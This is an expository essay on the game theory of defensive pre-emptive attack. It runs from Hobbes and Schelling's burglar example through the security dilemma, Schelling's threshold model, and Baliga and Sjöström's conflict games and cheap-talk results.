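# Defensive Pre-emptive Attack: How a Rival's Destructive Option Creates Pressure to Strike First

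## Why a defender might attack first

A defensive pre-emptive attack is an attack by an actor that would prefer peace but believes a rival is about to strike and expects to fare better by striking first. Scholars of game theory and international relations have studied it mainly as a problem between armed states, but the standard illustration is a burglary. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot. The burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to fire, or because he thinks the householder expects him to fire, and so on.

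Suppose an armed householder meets an armed burglar in a hallway, and neither wants to kill the other. The situation is still dangerous because each can kill the other, neither can count on surviving a shot, and neither knows what the other will do. If any one of these conditions were missing, there would be no good reason to shoot. The householder wouldn't need to shoot an unarmed burglar, he could wait if he were behind bulletproof glass, and both men would put their guns down if they knew each other's intentions.

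The gun in the other man's hand gives him a *destructive option*, which is an action an actor could take that would ruin or disable a rival, whether or not the actor wants to take it. The last part of the definition matters most because a burglar who doesn't want to shoot still can, and his rival cannot see what he wants.

The householder therefore wants to shoot the burglar only to remove a threat. If he could jam the burglar's gun by pressing a button, he would do that instead, whereas a man bent on murder would still want to shoot. Schelling made the same point in terms of gains. If each side prefers no war at all to even a successful surprise attack, there is no "fundamental" basis for attack, and each has a reason to strike only because the other may have one. He found the same structure outside war. Two business partners can each run off with the joint assets, and each suspects that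 the other is thinking about it. A gang under police pressure may kill a member to stop him informing, so the member may inform to save his life.

Everyday usage blurs the difference between pre-emptive and preventive attacks. A *pre-emptive attack* means striking first because the attacker believes the rival is about to strike. A *preventive attack* means striking now because the attacker expects the rival to become more dangerous later. A householder who shoots as a burglar raises his gun is pre-empting. If he shoots an unarmed burglar because the man will probably return next week with a gun, that is prevention. A preventive attacker usually has more time to decide than a pre-emptive one, who may have only moments, but his case is weaker because much can happen before the feared attack would come.

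The *first-strike advantage* is how much better an actor fares by striking first than if its rival strikes first. It can be large even when striking first has dreadful results. A householder who shoots first may face a trial and years of bad dreams, but still be far better off than if they had been shot. An actor with a *second-strike force*, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, is under less pressure to strike quickly.

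### Hobbes on fear and anticipation

Three centuries before Schelling, Thomas Hobbes made this kind of fear central to his political theory. Chapter 13 of his *Leviathan* (1651) describes life without government and names three principal causes of quarrel. Competition makes men invade for gain, "diffidence" (which then meant distrust) makes them invade for safety, and glory makes them invade for reputation. Only distrust can lead someone to attack a person he wants nothing from, because those who attack for gain or glory want what the attack itself brings them.

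Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal in ability, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. This equality gives them roughly equal hopes, so when two people want something that only one can have, they become enemies. Whoever plants a field or builds a house can expect others to join forces and take it, perhaps along with his life, and the new occupant then faces the same danger. Hobbes concluded that no way of securing oneself is "so reasonable, as anticipation", by which he meant mastering everyone one can, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger.

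He then extended the conclusion to people who do not want to conquer. Some men enjoy conquering and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they will not last long if they only defend themselves while the conquerors grow, so they must expand too.

What Hobbes called anticipation is broader than the hallway case. It includes subduing neighbours one by one until none can threaten you, even if none is about to attack, and most of it is preventive rather than pre-emptive. But the motive is the same, and in both cases people lack assurance that others won't attack. Hobbes defined war as the whole period in which people are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance that they won't, just as foul weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. His remedy was a common power strong enough to keep everyone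 in awe.

### The security dilemma

States have no such power above them. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) wrote that wherever groups live side by side without belonging to a higher unit, each worries that others will attack, dominate or annihilate it, so it acquires power to protect itself. This makes its neighbours less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power. Herz called this situation the *security dilemma*, and it explains why the two men in the hallway were carrying guns.

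Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that people can usually make themselves safer without alarming anyone but criminals, for example by barring their windows, avoiding dark streets or moving to a better neighbourhood. States have fewer such options, because an army that can hold a border can often cross it. Misunderstanding makes the problem worse. A government that thinks its peaceful intentions are obvious will assume that only an aggressor would object to its weapons, so it will take a frightened neighbour's objection as proof of hostile intent.

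Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. He considered this separately for military budgets and for crises. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, an arms race tends to peter out. In a crisis, budgets no longer matter, and there is a first-strike advantage if a state does better with its existing forces by striking first than by absorbing the other side's blow.

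His other variable is whether the two sides can tell attack and defence apart. Fixed fortifications can't be used to invade, but a mobile gun can defend an army at home or support it across the frontier. When defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise one another, and they can get warning of an aggressor's plans from what it buys. Combining the two variables gives four cases.

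| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but both sides may still find ways to be safe |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; build-ups give warning | Doubly stable |

The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is the weaker half of this scheme. Jervis conceded that it has no simple, unambiguous definition. An aggressor also wants forts, to hold one frontier while it attacks across another, and mobile anti-aircraft missiles can cover an advance. The balance between attack and defence also matters more for pre-emption, because a peaceful state may strike first if the advantage of attacking is great enough, even when everyone can see which kinds of weapon each state has bought.

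### Three games

Game theory can distinguish attacks made out of fear from those made for profit. In the tables below, A and B each choose to wait or to attack without knowing the other's choice. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. The outcome may not be good for either player.

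In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does best by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. The name comes from a story about two prisoners who are questioned separately and are each tempted to accuse the other.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

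Mutual attack is the only equilibrium. If B waits, A gets 4 by attacking and 3 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 2 by attacking and 1 by waiting.

In the *stag hunt*, each player prefers to stay peaceful if the other does and to attack if the other attacks. In Rousseau's story, hunters who all keep to their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

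| Stag hunt | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A attacks** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but Jervis listed several reasons why one might still desert: he may misunderstand the situation, fail to resist a rabbit when he sees one, or fear that another hunter is unreliable. Voicing that fear makes the problem worse, because it gives the others reason to doubt him. Vulnerability matters as well as trust, since a hunter who will starve if he misses tonight's meal may take the rabbit even if he trusts his companions.

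In *chicken*, each player wants to be aggressive if the other yields and to yield if the other is aggressive, because a collision is the worst outcome for both.

| Chicken | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

As Jervis noted, a prisoner's dilemma turns into chicken when war becomes so damaging that both sides rank it as the worst outcome, though each would still like to exploit the other. If neither player chooses at random, the equilibria of chicken are the two outcomes in which one side attacks and the other gives way.

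Fear of attack affects players differently in each game. In a prisoner's dilemma it makes no difference, since each player would attack even a rival it knew to be harmless. In chicken, expecting an attack is a reason to back down. The stag hunt is the only one of the three in which expecting an attack turns a peaceful player into an attacker, and this is the householder's position. Schelling assigned mutual peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to surprise −0.5. These payoffs match the stag hunt's order of preference, with a first-strike advantage of 1.

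### Which game did Hobbes describe?

Readers of Hobbes disagree about which payoff table fits his lawless state of nature, largely because they disagree about whether a typical person there would rather attack a peaceful neighbour or leave him alone. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn, 2021) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls called the state of nature the classical example of a prisoner's dilemma, and that David Gauthier agreed. Much of the chapter supports them, since Hobbes says a lot about gain and glory. But the people who would be glad to live within modest bounds do not fit, because they prefer mutual peace to conquest and nobody in a prisoner's dilemma does. This reading also leaves distrust out of the explanation, although Hobbes made it one of his three causes of conflict.

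*Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (Moehler 2009) argues for modeling the state of nature as a stag hunt, which philosophers often call the assurance game. The argument relies on Hobbes's distinction between two laws of nature, one requiring people to give up their unlimited rights and the other requiring them to keep their agreements. On Moehler's reading, people are willing to give up those rights if they can be sure that others will too, and cheating becomes a problem only once a society exists.

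Schaefer and Sohn raised two good objections. Mutual peace is also an equilibrium of the stag hunt, so the game cannot show that war is inevitable, as Hobbes set out to prove. The game also leaves out the conquerors, whom Hobbes plainly included. Dodds and Shoemaker (2002), in *Why We Can't All Just Get Along*, proposed a mixture in which "dominators" play as if in a prisoner's dilemma and "moderates" as if in a stag hunt. When the two meet, the dominator attacks regardless and the moderate does better by attacking than by staying passive, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium. Eggers sided with Dodds and Shoemaker in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, and the mixture does fit chapter 13 better than either pure game. In this mixture, a moderate may have reason to attack even another moderate, because he can't tell which type he faces.

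### Knowing, and knowing that the other knows

Game theorists use two terms to separate the layers of this kind of doubt. A fact is *mutual knowledge* if each side knows it. It is *common knowledge* if each side also knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Suppose two friends plan to meet at the swimming pool on Saturday, with a café as the fallback. On Friday each of them, alone, reads on the pool's website that it will be closed. The closure is now mutual knowledge, but neither knows whether the other has seen the notice, so one of them may still go to the pool to avoid leaving the other waiting there. If they had read the notice together, each seeing the other read it, the closure would have been common knowledge and both would have gone to the café.

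The same problem arises in the hallway, even if each man has learned that the other wants only to leave. The burglar may still shoot if he doubts that the householder knows this about him, because a householder who doesn't know it may be about to fire. Common knowledge of their peaceful wishes would remove that doubt at every level, but it would not guarantee peace, because mutual attack would still be an equilibrium of the stag hunt. Schelling assumed that two players who both see that peace is best for them will choose it, though he admitted that this is questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack. He then gave each player some chance of attacking anyway, made those chances known to both, and found that if either player's chance is above a certain threshold, both attack.

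## How a small chance of attack can justify striking first

Schelling (1958) worked out that threshold in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank. Two years later it became chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict*. The paper examines the intuition that if each side is slightly tempted to strike first, but not nearly enough to do it, their fears of each other should build until somebody attacks. Schelling called this a "multiplier" effect and asked whether it could happen to two players who calculate correctly or only to people who panic. If it can happen to calm players, even a tiny chance of attack might be enough to start a war.

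### An endless list of guesses

He began by writing the fears down as a list. The burglar may really want to shoot, and P1 is the chance of that. He may think that the householder really wants to shoot (P2), or think that the householder thinks that he does (P3), and so on. If any one of these is enough to make him fire, the chance that he fires is

1 − (1 − P1)(1 − P2)(1 − P3)…

with as many terms as anyone cares to add.

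The householder has no way to work out what the next number should be. Suppose he puts P1 at 5 per cent. If every later number is also 5 per cent, the first ten make a shot 40 per cent likely and an endless list makes it certain. If each number is half the one before, an endless list makes a shot just under 10 per cent likely. Both lists start from the same fact about the burglar, and the later numbers are guesses. Schelling pointed out that a player can extend the list only as far as his time and stamina allow. A theorist could fix every number by inventing a game in which a roulette wheel decides who learns what about whom, but we wouldn't learn much about burglars from it. Schelling needed a model that starts from very few facts and derives each side's fear from the other side's position.

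### The attack game

The payoffs are Schelling's, as given earlier. A successful surprise attack is worth h, which is 0.5 here, and the victim loses the same amount. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Schelling then added a number P for each player, the chance that the player attacks even though he should wait. He left open the reason for such an attack, which might be madness, a mistake that sends off the bombers, or the player secretly liking war more than the table shows. He insisted that both numbers are common knowledge, and he assumed that the players choose peace whenever it is best for both.

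Suppose P, the chance that a player attacks despite choosing to wait, is 0.2 for each player. If both choose to wait, the chance that both actually wait is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. There is a 0.16 chance that A attacks alone and gains 0.5, and a 0.16 chance that B attacks alone and A loses 0.5. The gain and loss cancel out, so the choice to wait is worth 0.64 to each player if both make it. If A attacks on purpose while B chooses to wait, A attacks alone 80 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

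| P = 0.2 for both | B chooses to wait | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses to wait** | 0.64, 0.64 | −0.4, 0.4 |
| **A attacks** | 0.4, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

Peace is still the best outcome for both, so both choose it. There is a 36 per cent chance that at least one of them attacks anyway, the same as if neither had considered the other's fears.

With P at 0.8 for each player, the numbers change character.

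| P = 0.8 for both | B chooses to wait | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses to wait** | 0.04, 0.04 | −0.1, 0.1 |
| **A attacks** | 0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

Each player now does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Without a binding agreement to wait, both attack and get nothing. Such an agreement would be worth only 0.04 to each.

### A threshold instead of a spiral

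It is easy to find the point at which peace gives way. Suppose B means to wait but will attack with probability P. If A waits, he gets 1 when B waits and −h when B attacks, so on average he gets (1 − P) − Ph. If A attacks, he gets h when B waits and 0 when B attacks, which averages (1 − P)h, or h − Ph. The term Ph appears on both sides and drops out, so waiting is better as long as

P < 1 − h.

If a successful surprise is worth 0.5 (h = 0.5), the limit is 50 per cent. If it were worth 0.9, nearly as much as peace, the limit would be only 10 per cent.

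Fear of being attacked first either leaves the risk of attack unchanged or makes attack certain, depending on whether B's chance of attacking, P, is above the limit. Below the limit, P isn't high enough to make A strike, so B has no reason to worry that A will attack out of fear. A then has no reason to worry that B is worried, and so on. Above the limit, P alone is enough to make A attack, whether or not B is afraid. B can make the same calculation, so he attacks too.

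If A's P stays at 0.2 while B's P rises from zero towards 0.5, A's expected payoff falls gradually to 0.25 and B's to 0.55. Just past 0.5, both payoffs drop abruptly to 0.

Whether the players choose to attack depends only on the larger of the two P's, and the steadier player, with the smaller P, may be the one who starts the war. If B's P is 0.8 and A's is 0.2, B expects 0.46 if both wait and 0.4 if he attacks while A waits, so he would rather both waited. But A expects −0.14 if both wait and 0.1 if he attacks while B waits, so he attacks, and B has to do the same.

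A crisis unfolds over time, so Schelling also tried a version in which the players take turns. He worked backwards from the end. The player with the last turn won't choose to attack, but may attack anyway with probability P. The player before him takes this into account, and so on back to the first turn. Each player's decision depends on the total chance that his rival will attack on one of the rival's remaining turns. A risk of 5 per cent a turn adds up to slightly more than half over 14 turns, and with that much risk ahead, whoever has the first turn attacks at once. If the total risk stays the same, spreading it over more turns, which Schelling treated as extra rounds of mutual suspicion, again makes no difference.

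He used the same limit, 1 − h, for this version. Given his own payoffs, the limit should be lower, because a player who attacks on his turn cannot be attacked at the same moment. The attacker gets 0.5 for certain, so with one rival turn left, a player should wait only if P is below a third. The players still either hold back throughout or fight immediately.

### Giving up the power to surprise

Because the limit depends on what a surprise attack is worth, a player can sometimes do better by becoming worse at attacking. Schelling showed this in a footnote, using an example in which A's P is 0.2 and B's is 0.6. If both choose to wait, A's expected payoff is 0.12, but he can raise it to 0.2 by attacking. So he attacks, B expects this and attacks too, and both get 0.

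Now suppose that A can't achieve surprise even when he tries, so attacking a waiting B earns him nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.08 to him. B knows that A has no reason to attack, so both wait, and losing the military advantage leaves A 0.08 better off. On these payoffs, both would also wait if just over half of A's attempts at surprise would fail.

B has to be able to see the change, or he will keep expecting an attack. Schelling suggested that A might even pay to improve B's alert system. He compared the two players to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on the firm's vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

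### When a surprise attack would be a catastrophe

These figures make peace look sturdy. A neighbour with a 40 per cent chance of attacking is a frightening one, yet with h at 0.5 the right response is to wait. This is because the victim of a surprise loses only 0.5, which is no more than a player throws away by attacking a peaceful rival. Schelling's general rule covers other payoffs. Waiting is the better choice as long as

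P / (1 − P) < (cost of attacking wrongly) / (cost of wrongly failing to attack).

A player who strikes a rival who would have stayed peaceful loses the value of peace minus the value of a successful surprise attack. A player who waits for a rival who then strikes loses the value of a simultaneous attack minus the value of being surprised. In the original game both losses are 0.5, so P can rise to one half.

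Suppose the victim of a surprise attack loses D and the other payoffs stay the same. The rule becomes P / (1 − P) < 0.5 / D, or equivalently P < 0.5 / (0.5 + D).

| Loss from being surprised (D) | Highest P at which waiting is still better |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 4.5 | 10% |
| 9.5 | 5% |
| 99.5 | 0.5% |

In the bottom row, a player who is 99 per cent sure that his rival won't attack should still attack first. He would probably be destroying a harmless rival and giving up a peace he prefers, but the loss he guards against is about 200 times larger than the loss from giving up that peace.

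The chance of war also jumps more sharply at the limit. With D at 9.5, two players who each have a 4 per cent chance of attacking will choose peace, and the chance that either attacks is about 8 per cent. If each player's chance of attacking rises to 6 per cent, war is certain.

However terrible the war would be, the limit is low only if striking first would avoid most of the damage. Suppose a player loses 9.5 if he is surprised and 9 if both sides attack at once. Waiting then leaves him only 0.5 worse off than if he had attacked at the same moment, and the limit goes back up to 50 per cent. The danger is greatest when a player expects to be ruined if he waits but to suffer fairly little damage if he attacks.

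### How much rests on the assumptions

Schelling made both players' P's public because the endless list of guesses would otherwise return, but this also removes most of the doubt that made the hallway dangerous. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, each side's P is 2 per cent, and each knows the other's figure. By Schelling's reasoning, nobody attacks. But if B wrongly suspects that A puts B's figure at 6 per cent, B will expect A to strike and should therefore strike first, even though both true figures are well under the limit. The finding that fear cannot multiply therefore applies to players who have no private doubts, whereas governments generally keep their motives private.

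His assumption that both players will choose peace is also open to doubt. In the table for P = 0.2, a player who expects an attack loses 0.4 by waiting and nothing by attacking, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. The economist Roger Myerson has explained why theorists shouldn't assume such outcomes away. His *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) describes a stag hunt in which two friendly people get 50 each and two aggressive people get 20 each. When a friendly person meets an aggressive one, the friendly person gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 40.

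Myerson imagined two islands whose inhabitants play this game every day. People on one island expect friendliness and get 50, while people on the other expect aggression and get 20. The islanders are equally rational and face the same payoffs. Anyone on the second island who is friendly alone will get 0, so the aggression persists until something changes everyone's expectations together.

The argument relies on an idea from an earlier chapter of Schelling's book. When a game has several equilibria, players may expect, and therefore play, the one that the game's history or setting draws their attention to. Two states with a long record of fighting each other might well expect the equilibrium in which both attack.

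There may be very little room for such expectations, because the limit applies to the total chance that a rival will attack, for whatever reason, and P already takes up part of it. With D at 9.5 and P at 4 per cent, a player has to be about 99 per cent sure that his rival will choose peace. Schelling said that P could include the chance that someone attacks just to be on the safe side. But a P that includes attacks made out of fear should rise as fear rises, whereas the rest of his argument treats P as settled before the players start worrying about each other.

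Schelling described two cases in which this happens, and in both he dropped the assumption that each side is a single person who makes a firm decision. In one, a man shoots because he is nervous. The more likely he thinks the burglar is to fire, the more likely he is to fire himself, and the burglar reacts the same way. Suppose each man's chance of shooting is 2 per cent plus half of the other's chance. Both chances then rise to 4 per cent, so fear has doubled the risk. If each man adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both end up at 20 per cent. If each adds the whole of it, the figures keep climbing and never settle.

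The other case is a group that votes on whether to attack. Its members have different values, so some will favour an attack when the danger is slight and others only when it is great. If chance also affects the vote, for example because some members are absent that day, a greater danger makes a majority for war somewhat more likely but not certain. The enemy sees this and becomes more dangerous in turn.

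Governments are more like the voting group than the householder. In the preceding chapter of his book, Schelling wrote that no government has a firm plan for every contingency, because nobody can fully predict how a collective decision will go. The all-or-nothing result therefore fits two careful individuals better than two states. For states, a small baseline risk may grow gradually as well as suddenly.

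### Where the idea of stability came from

Fear that feeds on itself but eventually levels off has a close parallel in economics. In John Maynard Keynes's 1930s theory, extra spending becomes somebody's income, that person spends part of it, and so on, until total income has risen by some multiple of the original amount. Wilson (2019) argued in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* that Schelling got the idea of stability from this theory. That idea became central to debates about nuclear strategy and arms control.

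Wilson, who interviewed and corresponded with Schelling before Schelling's death in 2016, found a history that differs from the usual account, in which stability follows from the logic of deterrence or from game theory. Schelling had spent perhaps a hundred hours reading a game theory book before he wrote the paper, but he had spent much of the 1940s building Keynesian models of the national economy. The attack game disappointed him because he had wanted to see probabilities rise, and it produced two decisions instead. He then built a model of fallible warning systems, in which each side keeps adjusting its chance of attacking by mistake in response to the other side's.

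The word "stable" means different things in these two models. In the attack game, peace is stable if neither player would choose to attack. In the warning-system model, a pair of probabilities is stable if it returns to the same values after a disturbance. Wilson compares this to a curved dish that rocks back to rest when nudged, unlike a pencil balanced on its end, which falls over. Schelling tested for this kind of stability by multiplying the strength of A's reaction to B by the strength of B's reaction to A. The pair is stable if the product is below 1. For the two nervous men, the product is 0.25 when each adds half of the other's chance and 0.81 when each adds nine-tenths. Schelling had used the same kind of test on national income since the 1940s, with graphs on which two lines cross.

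The economics and the nuclear model match closely, and Wilson convincingly explains how Schelling came to the idea. He doesn't show that nobody else had it. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, notes that historians still disagree about which of three strategists, Schelling, Albert Wohlstetter or Bernard Brodie, had it first. Jerome Wiesner, another early advocate, drew his notion of stability from engineering and cybernetics. In his 2013 recollections, Schelling gave much of the credit to Wohlstetter's essay "The Delicate Balance of Terror", but it came out in January 1959, after the paper on surprise attack. According to Wilson, Wohlstetter and others borrowed the word "stability" from Schelling and applied it to plans they had drawn up years before to protect American bombers and missiles.

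### Stability and threats

Gavin, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, makes the more basic complaint that Schelling's aims conflicted. Schelling wanted to make nuclear war less likely, but he also wanted the United States to get its way by threatening it. In July 1961, when the Soviet Union was pressing the Western powers over Berlin, he sent President Kennedy a memo on how to use nuclear weapons if fighting broke out. He advised choosing targets for what the explosions would signal to Moscow, and treated destroying the targets as "incidental". Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, thought this hopeless. He said years later that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans would answer with twelve, until somebody sought the advantages of a first strike.

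The attack game helps explain Nitze's worry. A state that makes this kind of threat deliberately raises the chance that it will attack, which may frighten a rival into giving way. But Schelling's two players can only wait or attack, and once the chance of being attacked passes the limit, the rival does best to attack. A government that pressures a rival this way would need to know the rival's limit, which depends on payoffs that only the rival knows.

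Gavin also argues that Schelling and his colleagues paid too much attention to weapons and too little to politics. They feared a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor, but by December 1941 American demands on Japan had already made war very likely, and both governments knew it. The Berlin crisis ended in a political bargain that had little to do with the nuclear balance, with the Americans agreeing to keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons.

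Schelling's arithmetic still holds, but he took the numbers as given, and politics can change the value of peace. A state has less to lose by going to war if its rival is cutting off its oil or occupying land it claims. If peace in the original game is worth 0.6 instead of 1, the loss from attacking by mistake falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the limit on P falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent, even if neither side acquires a new weapon or becomes more likely to attack by mistake.

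## Doubt about the other side's motives, and what talk can do

Each of Schelling's two players knew the exact chance that the other would attack, so their fear never multiplied. Governments can only guess at that chance. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) built a game in *Arms Races and Negotiations* in which each side knows how willing it is to attack but has only a rough idea of how willing the other is. In this game fear does multiply, sometimes until everyone attacks even though almost nobody wanted to.

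### The conflict game

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) contains the simplest version. Two leaders decide at the same time whether to attack or wait. Attacking carries a penalty c, which can include money, lives, public anger or a bad conscience. If only one leader attacks, the attacker gains m and the other loses d, which is larger than m. The table shows one leader's payoffs.

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
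|---|---|---|
| **Leader waits** | 0 | −d |
| **Leader attacks** | m − c | −c |

Both leaders know m and d, which are the same for both. Each knows his own c, but knows only that his rival's c is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum M.

A leader whose c is below m is an aggressor, who does better by attacking, whatever the rival does. A leader whose c is above d always waits, because he would lose more by attacking than by being attacked. Everyone in between is a matcher, who wants to wait if the rival waits and attack if the rival attacks. Two matchers who each knew the other was a matcher would be playing a stag hunt.

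A rival's attack lowers a leader's payoff by d if he has waited, but by only m if he has attacked too, because he then loses just the gain from catching the rival off guard. Attacking therefore works like insurance, and becomes more attractive as the rival becomes more likely to attack. Economists call actions with this property *strategic complements*.

### How the fear spreads

Suppose m is 1, d is 4 and M is 5. Then 20 per cent of leaders are aggressors, 60 per cent are matchers and 20 per cent always wait.

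A matcher whose c is 1.5 would wait if he were sure that his rival would, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival is an aggressor. If he waits, his expected loss is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8. If he attacks, he loses 1.5 but has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 1, so his expected loss is 0.7. He therefore attacks, and so does everyone else whose c is below 1.6.

His rival can work this out too, and so expects an attack from anyone below 1.6, which is 32 per cent of leaders instead of 20. With that much danger, everyone below 1.96 should attack. That makes 39 per cent, which pushes the cutoff up to about 2.18, and then to 2.31. Each step is 0.6 times as long as the one before, so the cutoff gets closer and closer to 2.5 and never passes it. In general, leaders attack if their c is below

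mM / (M − (d − m)).

With a cutoff of 2.5, half of all leaders attack, though only a fifth are aggressive by nature. If only the aggressors attacked, 64 per cent of pairs would stay at peace, but only 25 per cent do. Even when both leaders are matchers, at least one attacks three times out of four.

This is the multiplier that Schelling was looking for. It has the same arithmetic as Keynes's multiplier, because each frightened group alarms a further, smaller group. But these are steps in an argument and take no time. Two leaders can each reason through them alone and attack at the same moment, though neither has done anything to alarm the other.

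The result depends heavily on d, the loss from being attacked while waiting. In the next table, m stays at 1 and M at 5, so aggressors are always 20 per cent of leaders.

| Loss from being attacked while waiting (d) | Leaders who attack |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 4.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 100% |

When d reaches 5, no leader is peaceful enough to wait regardless of what happens, and nothing stops the fear from spreading to everyone. If d is higher still, it hardly matters how few aggressors there are. For example, with d at 6 and m at 0.05, only one leader in a hundred is an aggressor, but each step is now longer than the one before, and everyone attacks by the eighteenth step.

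### Gaps that stop the spread

These examples assume that every cost is equally likely. For other distributions of costs, Baliga and Sjöström worked out a "multiplier condition". Let F(c) be the share of leaders whose cost of attacking is below c. If F(c) × d is at least c for every possible c, everyone attacks, however small m is. Here F(c) × d is what a leader with cost c expects to lose by waiting if everyone with a lower cost attacks.

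The condition is hard to meet because there have to be enough leaders at every level of cost to frighten those at the next level into attacking. Suppose d is still 6, m is still 0.05 and one leader in a hundred is still an aggressor, but the other 99 all have a cost of 3. If only aggressors attack, each of the 99 would lose 0.06 on average by waiting and nearly 3 by attacking, so they all wait. They would still all attack if they all expected it, as in any stag hunt, but a few aggressors can no longer force them to. For the same reason, a few greedy states didn't set off a spiral in an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, which had only two types of state, greedy and security-seeking.

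The spiral also requires doubt on both sides. If everyone knows one leader's cost, and it isn't very low, there is an equilibrium in which both sides almost always wait when m is small. The spiral therefore seems more likely between governments that know little about each other than between old rivals with fairly definite views of each other. The size of the multiplier depends on how such doubts are distributed among real governments, which nobody has measured.

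### When fear keeps the peace

In other situations the fear of being attacked makes leaders more cautious. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, compared the two patterns and found that fear makes a leader attack if a rival's attack would hurt him more when he has waited. Fear makes him hold back if the rival's attack would hurt him more when he has attacked too, because the two sides then collide, as in the game of chicken.

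If each side in the first example loses an additional 5 when both attack, a rival's attack reduces an attacker's payoff by 6 but a waiting leader's by only 4. Leaders with a c below 1 would still attack a rival who was sure to wait, but some of them now wait because the rival might attack too. As a result, 14 per cent attack, fewer than the 20 per cent who would attack a harmless rival.

Reassuring a frightened rival makes everyone safer, but in a game of chicken, a side that looks soft invites a challenge. The political scientist Joseph Nye has noted that people often treat the First World War as an unwanted spiral of hostility and the Second as a failure to deter Hitler.

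In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) tried to identify when fear of being attacked makes a side more likely to attack. In their model, two sides share a territory, and either may try to seize more of it. If only one does, the other can give way or fight. Fear makes attack more likely when moving first greatly improves the chance of winning, war does fairly little damage, and each side cares more about keeping its own land than about gaining the other's. Otherwise the game resembles chicken, where a side that expects an attack is more inclined to hold back.

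On this view, much of the Cold War was a series of games of chicken. During the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev told an American visitor that the city was not worth a war to the United States. When the visitor asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, Khrushchev said no, but that the Americans would be the ones who had to cross a frontier.

The part about wars that do little harm does not apply to a surprise attack. A side that loses territory in this model can always avoid war by accepting the loss, but the victim of a surprise attack has no chance to concede first. The two economists acknowledged that if attacks led straight to war, each side's fear could increase the other's even when war was very harmful. So the horror of nuclear war doesn't prove that two nuclear rivals are playing chicken.

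### What free messages can do

Talking may not settle two leaders' doubts about each other's motives, because each wants his rival to wait, whatever he is planning himself. An aggressor will therefore promise peace as readily as anyone else. Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for messages like these, which bind nobody and which the sender loses nothing by sending. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that the incentive to promise peace regardless of one's plans makes communication especially difficult in a stag hunt.

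A scheme in which tougher leaders speak harshly and gentler ones speak softly fails, because tough leaders would rather send the soft message than alarm the rival with a harsh one. Baliga and Sjöström proved that when the multiplier condition holds, any scheme that splits leaders at a single level of toughness ends with everyone attacking.

But a stranger scheme works. Before acting, both leaders say "Hawk" or "Dove" at the same time. The toughest and gentlest leaders say "Dove", and a small group in the middle says "Hawk". They then act as follows.

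| | Rival says "Hawk" | Rival says "Dove" |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader says "Hawk"** | Both wait | Both attack |
| **Leader says "Dove"** | Both attack | The toughest attack, the gentlest wait |

Suppose M is 5, d is 6 and m is just under 0.009, so fewer than one leader in 500 is an aggressor. Without talk, everyone attacks. With talk, the toughest 8 per cent of leaders, whose c is below 0.4, say "Dove" and attack. The next 2 per cent, whose c is between 0.4 and 0.5, say "Hawk". The remaining 90 per cent say "Dove" and wait if they hear "Dove" in return. About 81 per cent of pairs stay at peace.

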